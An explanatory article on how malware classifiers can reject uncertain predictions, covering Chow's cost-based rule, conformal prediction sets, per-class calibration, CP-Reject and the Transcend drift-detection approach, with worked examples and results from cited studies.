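# Accepting and rejecting malware classifier decisions with conformal prediction and uncertainty thresholds

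## Why a malware detector needs to reject some of its own predictions

Classification with rejection lets a classifier leave some cases undecided. In malware detection, the classifier labels each file as benign or malicious, and a rejection rule then either accepts the label or withholds it and sends the file for further analysis. Researchers also call this abstention or selective classification, and security teams often speak of quarantine. Most rejection rules use either an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong, or conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new file with earlier labelled examples of each class.

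### From a file to a label

A learned detector works on features, a list of numbers that software computes from the file. For Windows programs, a common choice is the feature set of EMBER, a public collection of 750,000 benign and 800,000 malicious files from 2017 and 2018. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob, 2025) uses EMBER's 2,381 numbers to describe each file. Some come from parsing the file's header, sections, and imported and exported functions, while others, such as a histogram of byte values, need no parsing. All of them can be computed without running the program. Android detectors work similarly. Drebin, a widely used one, records which permissions, web addresses and app components from a long list are present in an app.

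A training algorithm fits a model to files with known labels. The model then uses the features of a new file to compute a score between 0 and 1, which most systems treat as the probability that the file is malware. A cut-off, 0.5 by default, converts the score into a label.

Developers divide their labelled files into three sets. They fit the model on the training set and use the validation set to make the remaining choices, including the rejection threshold. The test set represents future files, so it must play no part in any choice. The training set is unsuitable for choosing the threshold because the model has already fitted those files and makes too few mistakes on them to learn from. Yumlembam and colleagues used 60% of their files for training, 10% for calibration and 30% for testing. "Calibration" can mean two things here. In conformal methods, a calibration set holds the labelled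 examples against which the method compares a new file. Calibrating a model's probabilities means adjusting them until, say, 90% of the files scored 0.9 are malware. Many papers use one held-out set for both purposes and for choosing the threshold.

### Two errors with different prices

Suppose a detector receives 1,000 files, 900 benign and 100 malicious. These counts are invented, but *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) treats the same nine-to-one ratio as realistic for Android apps. The detector labels 108 files as malware, of which 90 are malicious and 18 are benign (false positives). It labels the other 10 malicious files as benign (false negatives).

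Precision is the share of malware labels that are right, which is 90 of 108, or 83%. Recall is the share of malicious files that the detector labels malware, which is 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 86.5%, and is close to the lower one when they differ a lot. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 97.2%, but a detector that labelled every file benign would reach 90%.

A false negative lets malware run, and one infected machine can be enough to start a breach. A false positive, or false alarm, blocks a program that somebody needs. AV-Comparatives notes in *Details of False Alarms* (2026), an appendix to its March 2026 test round, that no antivirus product is free of them. AV-TEST counts false alarms in its tests because they can disturb work as much as attacks do, according to its *Test Modules under Windows*. The detector above raises a false alarm on 2% of benign files.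 If only one file in 1,000 were malicious, that rate would produce about 20 false alarms for every real detection. Which kind of error does more harm depends on the site, and a rejection rule that counts all errors alike ignores this difference.

### Drift, and confident mistakes

All these figures are based on the assumption that new files resemble the training files, which becomes less true over time. This change is called drift, whether it comes with time or from moving to a different collection of files. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three forms: a change in the frequency of features, in the proportion of malware, or in the relation between features and label, as when a new malware family has the same features as benign apps. In practice, researchers can't easily tell how much error each form causes, so those in security tend to call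 all three concept drift. Malware authors cause much of it on purpose, since they earn money by evading detection. They add functions, disguise their code and adapt it to new environments. Drift may be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) rates the abrupt kind as the easiest to detect.

How much performance a detector loses on new files varies a great deal. Yumlembam and colleagues trained a combined model on EMBER, and it reached 99.56% recall on held-out EMBER files. On BODMAS, a collection from 2019 and 2020, F1 was still 99.10%. On a third collection, made up largely of packed programs, whose contents a packer has compressed or encrypted, precision stayed at 98.41% but recall fell to 71.22%, so more than a quarter of the malicious files passed as benign. (The paper prints an F1 of 72.16% for this collection,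 which cannot be right, because those two figures imply about 82.6%. The printed accuracy is also 72.16%, so this looks like a copying error.) Time alone can do similar harm to Android detectors. Herzog and colleagues followed detectors for 30 months, retraining them monthly on 400 new labels, and every one lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month on their main dataset. On older datasets the scores mostly held or improved, so the rate of decay depends heavily on the data.

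Drift is a more serious problem because a detector can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar files. Its probability does sometimes drop towards 0.5 on them, and a file scored 55% benign and 45% malware is an obvious candidate for a second look. But a typical classifier learns only where the boundary between the two classes lies, and its probability mostly reflects how far a file is from that boundary. A new kind of file can be far from the boundary on the wrong side. The two class probabilities must also add up to one, so the model has no output for "neither of these".

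*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates two reasons to reject a prediction. Ambiguity rejection covers files in a region where the model cannot tell the classes apart, and novelty rejection covers files too unlike anything in the training data. According to the survey, models that learn only the boundary between classes support ambiguity rejection but generally not novelty rejection, because they do not estimate how common similar files were in training.

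Malware detectors can be wrong even when they are most confident. DRMD had the highest F1 in the comparison by Herzog and colleagues, but 13.0% of its most confident 1% of predictions were wrong, compared with about 8.1% expected for predictions picked at random. A rule that rejects only low-confidence predictions would accept all of DRMD's confident mistakes.

### What a rejection rule can get right and wrong

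The rule can accept or reject a prediction that is right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. Right predictions that it accepts are correctly accepted, and wrong ones that it rejects are correctly rejected. If it rejects a right prediction, that prediction is incorrectly rejected, and somebody has to check a file that already had the right label. If it accepts a wrong prediction, that prediction is incorrectly accepted, which is dangerous because nobody looks at the file again. The acceptance rate, which many papers call coverage, is the share of all predictions that the rule accepts.

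Here are the same 1,000 files after an invented rule has gone through them.

| File and label | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, labelled benign | 832 | 50 | 882 |
| Benign, labelled malware (false positive) | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Malicious, labelled malware | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Malicious, labelled benign (false negative) | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| All files | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The rule accepts 920 of 1,000 predictions (92%), of which 10 are wrong, and rejects 80, of which 18 are wrong. The error rate falls from 2.8% across all predictions to 1.1% among accepted ones. Precision rises to 95%, recall to 93% and F1 to 94%.

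Percentages for the four outcomes can be misleading because their denominators differ. Yumlembam and colleagues divide correct acceptances by the number of right predictions and correct rejections by the number of wrong ones. By that count, this rule correctly rejects 64% of the errors (18 of 28) and incorrectly accepts 36%, though only 1.1% of the predictions it accepts are wrong.

The improved recall also excludes the rejected files held in quarantine. Of the 100 malicious files, the detector now stops 78 by itself, quarantines 16 and lets 6 through. The system's overall performance depends on what happens to those 16. Analysts may take each file apart, or an automated system may run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. Both take resources. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, so labeling the 80 files rejected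 here would take a full day. Herzog and colleagues quote Kaspersky's count of 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025, or more than 2,200 a day.

Rejecting more files usually lowers the error rate among the accepted ones, so a rule can reach a very low error rate by accepting almost nothing. An error rate therefore means little without the acceptance rate. Even together, the two rates don't show which files the rule rejects, and that matters too. If all 62 incorrect rejections were malicious files that the detector had correctly labelled malware, the four outcome counts and the acceptance rate would stay the same, but the accepted files would include only 28 correct detections, and F1 would be 84.8%, lower than with no rejection.

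### Chow's rule: putting a price on each decision

If the detector's probabilities were exact, there would be a best rule. C. K. Chow worked it out in 1970 for the case where all errors cost the same. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the version for unequal errors. Let $p$ be the probability that a file is malware, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false positive and $c_R$ the cost of rejecting a file. Right labels cost nothing. For each file there are three choices:

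- labelling it benign costs $p \cdot c_{FN}$ on average;
- labelling it malware costs $(1-p) \cdot c_{FP}$ on average;
- rejecting it costs $c_R$ whatever the file turns out to be.

Rejection is cheapest when $c_R$ is smaller than both of the other two, that is, when

$$\frac{c_R}{c_{FN}} < p < 1 - \frac{c_R}{c_{FP}}.$$

If a site assigns a loss of 1 to a rejection, 10 to a missed malicious file and 100 to a false alarm, the lower limit is 1/10 = 0.10 and the upper limit is 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. The system passes a file as benign if its malware probability $p$ is below 0.10, labels it malware if $p$ is above 0.99, and sends it for analysis otherwise. At $p = 0.95$, the expected loss is 5 for a malware label and 9.5 for a benign label, so rejection, with a loss of 1, is the best choice. Without the option to reject, the cut-off would be 100/110, about 0.91, and the system would block that file.

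If the two error costs are swapped, the rejection band runs from 0.01 to 0.90 instead. Raising the cost of rejection narrows the band until it closes at $c_R = c_{FN}c_{FP}/(c_{FN}+c_{FP})$, which is about 9.1 here. Above that value, rejecting is never the lowest-cost choice. In Chow's original case, both errors cost 1, so the band is symmetric around 0.5 and closes at $c_R = 0.5$.

At the same prices, the invented rule in the table lowers the total cost from 1,900 to 540. Without rejection, the 18 false positives and 10 false negatives cost 1,900. With rejection, the four accepted false positives cost 400, the six accepted false negatives cost 60 and the rejected files cost 80. If the ten accepted errors had instead been nine false positives and one false negative, the total would have been 990, so the number of accepted errors alone does not determine the cost.

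Chow's rule is optimal only if $p$ is the true probability, and Hendrickx and colleagues advise against the rule when a model has estimated $p$ from data, as malware detectors always do. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of each limit $p$ falls, not on its exact value. But even the correct side is hard to determine when the upper limit is 0.99. If 5% of the files that a detector scores above 0.99 are benign, each malware label there costs 5 on average, five times the cost of a rejection, and the rule still accepts those labels.

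Choosing a threshold directly on labelled validation files requires only a score that tends to rank wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones, whatever the score's scale. Calibrating the probabilities does not guarantee such a ranking. Herzog and colleagues give the extreme case of a detector that assigns its overall accuracy as the confidence of every prediction. That confidence is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate errors from correct labels. Much of the later work on malware therefore looks for scores that rank predictions better than the raw probability does, including entropy-based uncertainty scores and conformal p-values. A conformal p-value depends only on where a file's score falls among those of earlier examples. The threshold is still chosen on old files, so drift can make it unreliable, as it can the detector.

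## Conformal prediction sets as a rule for accepting and rejecting

Conformal prediction uses p-values to build a set of the labels it cannot rule out. For a malware detector, that set contains one label, both or neither, and the simplest rejection rule accepts only files whose set contains exactly one label.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces conformal prediction to papers that Gammerman, Vovk and others published in 1998 and 1999. The method works with any classifier, including nearest neighbours and support-vector machines (Shafer and Vovk, 2007, *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*). The original form, full conformal prediction, adds the new file to the training data with each possible label in turn and retrains the model each time, so a malware detector would have to train twice for every file it receives. Split conformal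 prediction, also called inductive conformal prediction, dates from 2002 and trains the model only once.

### From a score to a set of labels

The split procedure has five steps.

1. Fit the classifier on the training set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, a number that grows as label $y$ fits file $x$ less well. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to $y$.
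3. Compute the scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ of the $n$ calibration files, each with its true label.
4. For a new file $x$, try both labels. Compute $s(x, y)$ for each and convert it into a p-value:

$$p^y = \frac{1 + |\{i : S_i \ge s(x, y)\}|}{n + 1}$$

5. Return every label whose p-value exceeds the significance level ε.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new file itself, so no p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. With fewer than 19 calibration files, the method cannot exclude a label at ε = 5%.

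As an example with invented numbers, take a calibration set of 999 files and a new file that the classifier gives a malware probability of 0.80. The new file's score is therefore 0.20 for the label malware and 0.80 for benign. Suppose 109 calibration files have a score of 0.20 or more, and 11 have a score of 0.80 or more. The p-value of malware is then 110/1,000 = 0.11 and that of benign is 12/1,000 = 0.012. At ε = 5%, the prediction set contains only malware, so the rule accepts that label. At ε = 1% the set contains both labels, and at ε = 15% it is empty. Lowering ε tightens the bound on the error rate but makes the prediction sets larger.

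Credibility and confidence describe the file without fixing ε. The file's credibility is the larger p-value, 0.11, which belongs to the predicted class. Its confidence is 0.988, which is one minus the other p-value, 0.012. The set contains exactly one label when ε is at least 0.012 and less than 0.11.

### The guarantee and the assumption behind it

The prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε if the $n$ calibration files and the new file are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the $n + 1$ files is equally likely. Files drawn independently from the same distribution are exchangeable. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor or $n$ is small.

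*Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) gives the proof in a few lines. If the files are exchangeable, the new file's score with its true label is equally likely to hold any of the $n + 1$ ranks when placed among the $n$ calibration scores. Its p-value is ε or less only when it is among the $\lfloor ε(n+1) \rfloor$ largest, and the chance of that is at most ε. With 999 calibration files and ε = 5%, the set misses the true label only if the new score is one of the 50 largest out of 1,000.

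Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when no two scores are equal, the probability that a set contains the true label also cannot exceed 1 − ε + 1/(n+1). The sets therefore contain the true label about as often as the user asked, but they may still be uninformative. A predictor that ignored the file and returned both labels 95% of the time and no label 5% of the time would meet the 95% guarantee exactly.

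Several ordinary practices break exchangeability. Training files cannot serve as calibration files because their scores are too low. Choosing between two models by their error on the calibration set also voids the guarantee, which is a risk when one held-out set serves several purposes. Drift also breaks exchangeability. If the calibration files come from January and the new ones from June, the score of a June file from an unfamiliar family can rank anywhere among the calibration scores.

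The 95% coverage is also an average over files and possible calibration sets. Coverage could be 99% on ordinary programs and far lower on packed ones. It also varies between calibration sets, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution when files are independent and scores have no ties. Its mean is about 95%, and its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points for 999 calibration files and 2.2 points for 99. A developer with 99 calibration files could easily end up with a detector whose sets hold the true label only 92% of the time, with no sign of the shortfall.

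### Accepting one-label sets

For two classes there are four possible sets:

- {malware}: only the p-value of malware exceeds ε, and the rule accepts the malware label.
- {benign}: only the p-value of benign exceeds ε, and the rule accepts the benign label.
- {benign, malware}: both labels are plausible, and the rule rejects the file as ambiguous.
- the empty set: neither label is plausible, and the rule rejects the file as novel.

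*Classification with Reject Option*, by Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), gives this reading and matches the last two cases to the ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection that Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) notes that earlier work tried to avoid empty sets, but treats them as a useful output.

Whether an empty set means a file is novel depends on the nonconformity score. With the common score, one minus the classifier's probability for a label, the procedure amounts to two cut-offs on the malware probability. The set includes benign when the probability is below one cut-off, and malware when it is above the other. If the two ranges overlap, files in the overlap get both labels and no file gets an empty set. If there is a gap between them, files in the gap get an empty set and no file gets both labels. Either way, the rejected files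 are those in a middle band, as under Chow's rule, but the limits of the band come from the ranks of calibration scores instead of the losses assigned to errors and rejections. The example file got an empty set at ε = 15% only because its probability of 0.80 was less decisive than those of most calibration files.

A file from a new malware family that the classifier scores at 0.01 is outside that band, so the rule accepts the benign label. To reject the file, the rule needs a score that measures distance from known files. In one experiment, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use the distance from an example to its nearest neighbour with the same label. An example far from both classes then has two small p-values and an empty set. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method, although the guarantee holds for every choice. *Singleton-Optimized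 Conformal Prediction* (2025) introduces a score that gives more decisive output, with more one-label sets at the same coverage.

### Errors among the accepted files

The guarantee applies to all sets together, but a rejection rule accepts only some of them. Suppose a detector processes 10,000 files at ε = 5%, no set is empty, and half of the sets contain both labels. If the guarantee holds exactly, 500 sets omit the true label. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all 500 errors are among the 5,000 accepted files, whose sets contain one label, and 10% of the accepted labels are wrong.

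The general formula follows from sorting the errors by the size of the set. An empty set always misses the true label and a two-label set never does. Hence

$$ε = P(\text{empty}) + P(\text{one label}) \cdot σ, \qquad σ = \frac{ε - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{one label})},$$

where σ is the error rate among one-label sets. If 2% of the sets are empty and 60% hold one label, σ is 3/60, or 5%. If none is empty and only 20% hold one label, σ is 25%. At a fixed ε, a harder collection of files therefore produces fewer accepted labels, and more of them are wrong.

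Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues proved this formula after finding that earlier papers used conflicting ones. Their exact result applies to an online predictor that breaks ties between scores at random, learns the true label of each example right after predicting it, and adds the example to its data. Each set then misses the true label with probability exactly ε, independently of the others. The researchers concede that this setting has little practical use, because someone who is about to see the true label has little need for a prediction.

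The user can estimate the two probabilities in the formula by counting sets. Among $N$ new files with $e$ empty sets and $s$ one-label sets, $(Nε - e)/s$ estimates σ without any true labels. Like the guarantee, this estimate depends on exchangeability. If drift raises the true error rate above ε, the formula still uses ε, so the estimate will be too low.

A detector normally keeps one calibration set for many files, and an unlucky draw then affects all of them. To allow for this, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues run the predictor at a stricter level,

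$$\tilde{ε} = ε - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/δ)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration files, sets built at the corrected level miss the true label at most a share ε of the time. (The paper's bound on σ for this case has $\tilde{ε}$ in the numerator, but its argument supports only ε.) For ε = 5% and δ = 5%, the correction lowers the level to about 1.1% with 1,000 calibration files and to below zero with 500. The exact distribution in Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a much smaller correction, to about 3.9% with 1,000 files.

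The 2025 paper illustrates the formula with experiments on three public data sets, none of them about malware. On qsar-biodeg, a set of 1,055 examples, the nearest-neighbour score produced one-label sets for at most about 40% of examples, whatever the ε, so no threshold could bring the rejection rate below roughly 60%. The second experiment trained random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, on spambase, with 500 examples each for training and calibration, and repeated the test 1,000 times. Very low error rates were possible, though perhaps only with a great many rejections. The third added new labelled data in ten batches. The estimate of σ became noisy at large ε, where empty sets were common and accepted labels few. Two values of ε sometimes gave the same rejection rate but different error rates, in which case the smaller ε is better. All three experiments shuffled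 the data at random, so they did not test the formula under drift.

### CP-Reject: accepting by rank of confidence

Someone running a detector may prefer to start by choosing how many errors to tolerate. CP-Reject, a method from 2018, accepts as many predictions as it can from a batch of $N$ files while keeping the expected number of errors among them to at most a chosen number $k$. It ranks the files by conformal confidence and accepts predictions starting with the highest. *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision* (Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues, 2023) explains and extends this rule.

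Suppose the rule accepts every file with a confidence of at least λ and gives it the label with the larger p-value. If that label is wrong, the true label has the smaller p-value, which is at most 1 − λ. Under exchangeability, the probability that the true label has a p-value that small is at most 1 − λ. The rule therefore accepts at most $N(1-λ)$ wrong labels on average among $N$ files, and if it accepts $m$ files, their expected error rate is at most about $N(1-λ)/m$. For example, λ = 0.995 allows an average of at most 50 errors in 10,000 files. If the rule accepts 4,000 of those files, their expected error rate is at most about 1.25%.

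The rule needs a whole batch to count $m$, so it does not suit a detector that must decide on each file as it arrives. It also does not take credibility into account. A file with p-values of 0.004 and 0.001 has a confidence of 0.999 and goes near the top of the list, although its prediction set at ε = 5% is empty. Accepting only files with one-label sets would reject that file.

Johansson and colleagues tested the method on ten public data sets, again not about malware, with between 522 and 3,196 examples each. They split each set at random 100 times, trained decision trees and random forests, and rejected between 10% and 90% of the test examples. For each rejection rate, they compared the estimated accuracy of the accepted predictions with their actual accuracy. With random forests, the conformal estimate was off by 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.6 for the estimate based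 on the forest's own probabilities. Platt scaling, which fits a curve to a model's scores to turn them into calibrated probabilities, was off by 1.0.

The same paper estimates precision by calibrating separately on the examples the model predicts to be positive. For a malware detector, these would be the files it labels malware. With random forests, the conformal precision estimate was off by 1.4 points, compared with 3.6 for Platt scaling and 8.6 for the raw probabilities.

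Better estimates did not make the accepted predictions more accurate. After rejecting half of the examples, random forests with conformal confidence were right on 91.2% of the rest, compared with 91.8% for raw probabilities and 91.6% for Platt scaling. The conformal forests set aside part of their training data for calibration, which the raw forests did not. With conformal confidence, the user gains a trustworthy figure for the remaining error. *Multi-class Classification with Reject Option and Performance Guarantees using Conformal Prediction* (García-Galindo, López-De-Castro and Armañanzas, 2024) extended the approach to more than two classes, which a system that names malware families would need.

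### Separate calibration for each class

An overall error rate can hide a very uneven split between false positives and false negatives. Among 9,000 benign and 1,000 malicious files, ε = 5% allows 500 prediction sets to omit the true label. All 500 could belong to malicious files, so the detector could miss half of the malware and still meet the guarantee. Vovk (2012) noted that split conformal prediction was known to control only the overall error probability, and studied versions that control the error probability within groups.

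Label-conditional calibration compares a file only with calibration files of the class under test:

$$p^y = \frac{1 + |\{i : Y_i = y,\; S_i \ge s(x, y)\}|}{n_y + 1},$$

where $Y_i$ is the true label of calibration file $i$ and $n_y$ is the number of calibration files of class $y$. This is a special case of what statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates separately within any chosen categories. The proof by ranks now works inside each class. It needs exchangeability only there, so a change in the proportion of malware does no damage by itself.

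Suppose the 999 calibration files comprise 900 benign and 99 malicious ones, and the file to be classified is again the one with a malware probability of 0.80. Of the 11 calibration files with a score of 0.80 or more, 2 are benign, so calibrating each class separately lowers the p-value of benign from 0.012 to 3/901, or 0.003. Of the 109 files with a score of 0.20 or more, 49 are malicious, so the p-value of malware rises from 0.11 to 50/100, or 0.50. It rises because the classifier often gives malicious files a malware probability of 0.80 or less, which makes 0.80 quite typical of them. At ε = 1%, the rule can now accept the malware label, whereas pooled calibration left both labels in the set.

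Each class can have its own significance level. A false positive among accepted labels is a benign file whose prediction set lacks the benign label, so the level for benign files, $ε_B$, is an upper limit on such false positives as a share of all benign files. Likewise, the level for malicious files, $ε_M$, limits false negatives among accepted labels as a share of all malicious files.

Neither level limits the share of malware labels that are wrong. With both at 5%, the 9,000 benign files can produce 450 false positives. Even if 950 of the 1,000 malicious files get the set {malware}, precision is 950/1,400, or about 68%. Lowering $ε_B$ to 0.5% cuts the false positives to 45 and would raise precision to about 95% if all 950 detections remained. But a lower $ε_B$ keeps the benign label in more sets, which usually turns some detections into ambiguous rejections. Strict levels also require many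 calibration files. A set can exclude the benign label only if there are at least 199 benign calibration files at $ε_B$ = 0.5%, or 9,999 at 0.01%.

The error rate among accepted files of one class is harder to estimate than the overall error rate. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that the formula for σ would need the number of empty sets in each true class, but the true class of a new file is unknown. They suggest using the frequencies in the training data instead. Groups that can be identified from the file itself, such as packed and unpacked programs, avoid this problem. A developer could calibrate each group separately and count its empty and one-label sets.

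### Android apps on a real phone

Malware researchers adopted conformal prediction early. Georgiou, Konstantinidis and Papadopoulos (2016), in *Malware Detection with Confidence Guarantees on Android Devices*, combined it with a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network. The same group then used label-conditional calibration in a study published in *Neurocomputing* in 2018 and online as Papadopoulos, Georgiou and colleagues (2023), *Android Malware Detection with Unbiased Confidence Guarantees*.

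The researchers installed 1,866 malicious and 4,816 benign apps, one after another, on an LG phone. A program sent 1,200 random touch events to each app while they recorded the phone's state every five seconds, including memory, processor load, network traffic and calls between processes. They summarised the recordings in six ways to produce six feature sets. The figures below are for the best set, which used the difference between the median value during the run and the value before it.

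The classifier was a random forest of 100 trees, and the nonconformity score was one minus its predicted probability. The training data had 4,500 benign apps and either 1,500 or 500 malicious ones, and a fifth of each class, less one app, was used for calibration. The paper's p-value formula lacks the + 1 in the denominator, but the calibration set sizes of 899, 299 and 99 apps suggest that the experiments included it. Each test set had 300 apps of each class, and the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times with new random splits.

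In line with the guarantee, the share of sets without the true label stayed very close to ε for both classes at every practical level, even with the worst features and the fewest malicious apps. The researchers also built prediction sets directly from an ordinary forest's probabilities, and those omitted the true label too often for malicious apps and too rarely for benign ones.

The sets were often ambiguous, though, averaging 1.53 labels at ε = 5% with 1,500 malicious apps in training. With this nonconformity score, two-label and empty sets do not occur together, so an average above one means practically no set was empty. The published set sizes are therefore enough to calculate the share of accepted apps and their error rate.

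| ε | Labels per set | Accepted (one label) | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.53 | 47% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 1.34 | 66% | 15.1% |
| 15% | 1.20 | 80% | 18.6% |
| 20% | 1.08 | 92% | 21.7% |

If the detector accepted every app and chose the label with the larger p-value, it would be wrong on 23.1% of them. Rejecting a little over half of the apps cuts the error rate on the rest by more than half. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the result at ε = 5% as being sure about close to half of the applications while allowing only 5% errors, but about one in nine of the labels for those apps is wrong.

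The precision is also inflated because the test set has equal numbers of malicious and benign apps. At ε = 5%, about 43% of malicious apps and 5% of benign apps got the set {malware}. At those rates, 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign apps would produce 430 detections and 450 false positives, a precision of 49%.

The paper also compares the ordinary forest with its conformal version when each must choose one label for every app. With 500 malicious apps in training, the ordinary forest detected 13.9% of malicious test apps and the conformal version detected 74.7%, but false alarms on benign apps rose from 0.7% to 26.8%. Most of this change comes from a different cut-off. Both p-values depend only on the forest's probability, so choosing the label with the larger p-value is the same as moving the cut-off away from 0.5, which a developer can do without conformal prediction.

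Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that low credibility could reveal a new type of malware, because the app would look unusual for both classes. But their score gives the lowest credibility to apps near the forest's cut-off, and a new type of malware may not fall there. Their experiments could not settle this because randomly splitting one collection made the calibration and test apps exchangeable. In use, the calibration apps would be older than the apps the detector has to classify.

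## 2016 to 2017: Transcend turns conformal p-values into a drift alarm

A malware detector in use receives files newer than its calibration files, so the two sets may not be exchangeable. A group around Lorenzo Cavallaro at Royal Holloway, University of London, responded by using conformal p-values only to help judge whether to trust a label chosen by another classifier. Jordaney, Wang and colleagues called this procedure a conformal evaluator in *Misleading Metrics*, a 2016 poster. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) added thresholds for rejecting labels. Jordaney's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats* (2019), describes both in detail.

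### Judging a label that another classifier chose

Suppose a classifier gives a file the label $\hat y$. The evaluator computes a p-value for every class, as a conformal predictor does, and derives two numbers from them:

$$\text{credibility} = p^{\hat y}, \qquad \text{confidence} = 1 - \max_{y \ne \hat y} p^{y}.$$

Barbero and colleagues use an example with p-values of 0.32 and 0.08. If 0.32 is the p-value for malware and 0.08 is the p-value for benign, labelling the file malware gives a credibility of 0.32 and a confidence of 0.92, while labelling it benign gives a credibility of 0.08 and a confidence of 0.68. A conformal predictor could only produce the first pair, because it always picks the label with the larger p-value.

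Barbero and colleagues consider the two definitions equivalent in practice, given a reasonable nonconformity score, but the definitions can still lead to very different labels. In the phone experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, choosing the larger p-value changed many of the forest's labels, which raised both detections and false alarms. An evaluator would have kept the forest's labels and marked some as doubtful.

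Low credibility suggests drift because it should be rare without drift. If a new file is exchangeable with the calibration files of its true class, the p-value of its true label is 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time. If both of a file's p-values are that low, either the file is an unlucky draw or the assumption has failed. The probability that a file with low credibility has drifted also depends on how common drift is, so Barbero and colleagues go too far when they read low credibility as a high probability of drift. Among 10,000 benign files that have not drifted, about 500 will have a benign p-value of 0.05 or less.

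Jordaney describes what each combination of the two numbers suggests. High credibility with high confidence means that the file fits the predicted class and no other. High credibility with low confidence means that it also fits another class. Low credibility with high confidence means that it fits no known class, as expected with drift. Low credibility with low confidence means that another class fits the file better than the predicted one.

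### Early evidence that the scores move with drift

The 2016 poster compared the p-values of malicious Android apps in the Drebin collection, gathered from 2010 to 2012 to develop the detector of the same name, with those in Marvin, a later collection with apps from up to 2014. With a detector trained on the Drebin apps, the p-values fell sharply on the Marvin apps. Computing the p-values doesn't require true labels for the new apps, so Jordaney and colleagues proposed using the drop as a signal to retrain before anyone has checked those apps. However, their plot separates malicious from benign apps, which an operator could not do without labels.

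*Prescience* (Deo, Dash and colleagues, October 2016) tested another warning signal, the output of a Venn-Abers predictor, which converts a classifier's score into two probabilities. The predictor adds the new app to the calibration examples, first with one label and then with the other, and each time fits the non-decreasing step function that best maps scores to labels. If many calibration examples have similar scores, the assumed label barely affects the fit and the two probabilities are close, so a wide gap indicates an unusual app. In theory one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, but there is no practical way to tell which.

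Deo and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on 23,191 apps, calibrated them on another 11,595 and tested them on 89,404. The malicious test apps covered 17 quarters, from the start of 2012 to early 2016, and quarterly recall ranged from about 76% to nearly 100%. The average gap between the two probabilities rose as recall fell, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.92. The average distance of a combined probability from 0.5 fell along with recall, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. For one classifier, they suggested that an average gap above roughly 0.006 would indicate recall below 93%.

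These correlations rest on 17 quarterly averages, each covering between 23 and 5,182 malicious apps. The first quarter of 2016 broke the pattern for two of the three classifiers. Deo and colleagues also concede that heavy drift may void the calibration guarantee. Their signals can help show when a model has aged, but a quarterly average cannot identify the apps with wrong labels.

For single apps, they proposed a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of investigating an app depends on whether it is benign or malicious. In their example, investigating a benign app costs 1.5 and mislabeling it costs 3, while investigating a malicious app costs 1 and mislabeling it costs 4. Investigation then has the lowest expected cost when the probability that the app is benign is between 0.40 and 0.67. Like Chow's original rule, this one depends on accurate probabilities.

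### The alpha assessment

A threshold on credibility is only useful if right and wrong predictions have different credibilities. The alpha assessment, named after the usual symbol for a nonconformity score, checks this visually on labelled data. The developer takes one example out of the training set, trains the classifier on the rest, lets it label the example and computes the p-value. After repeating this for every example, the developer plots the p-values of correct and incorrect predictions side by side for each class. A clear gap suggests where to put the threshold. If the two groups overlap, the nonconformity score suits the data badly.

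Good classifiers make few mistakes on such data, so there may be too few incorrect predictions to plot. Barbero and colleagues explain that researchers then usually include the p-values for all classes, not just the predicted one. Jordaney similarly compares each example's p-value for its true class with its p-values for the other classes.

Drebin uses a linear support-vector machine, which separates the two classes with a flat boundary. Jordaney used closeness to this boundary as the nonconformity score, so an app's benign p-value is roughly the share of known benign apps that lie at least as close to the boundary as the app does. Within the Drebin collection, the detector found 92% of the malicious apps with 95% precision. Credibility averaged about 0.5 for the detector's correct labels and less than 0.2 for its wrong ones. Confidence was above 0.9 for both groups, so it did not distinguish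 them. The malicious apps also had rather low p-values for their own class, which Jordaney took as a warning that the boundary was loose on the malware side and might fail under drift.

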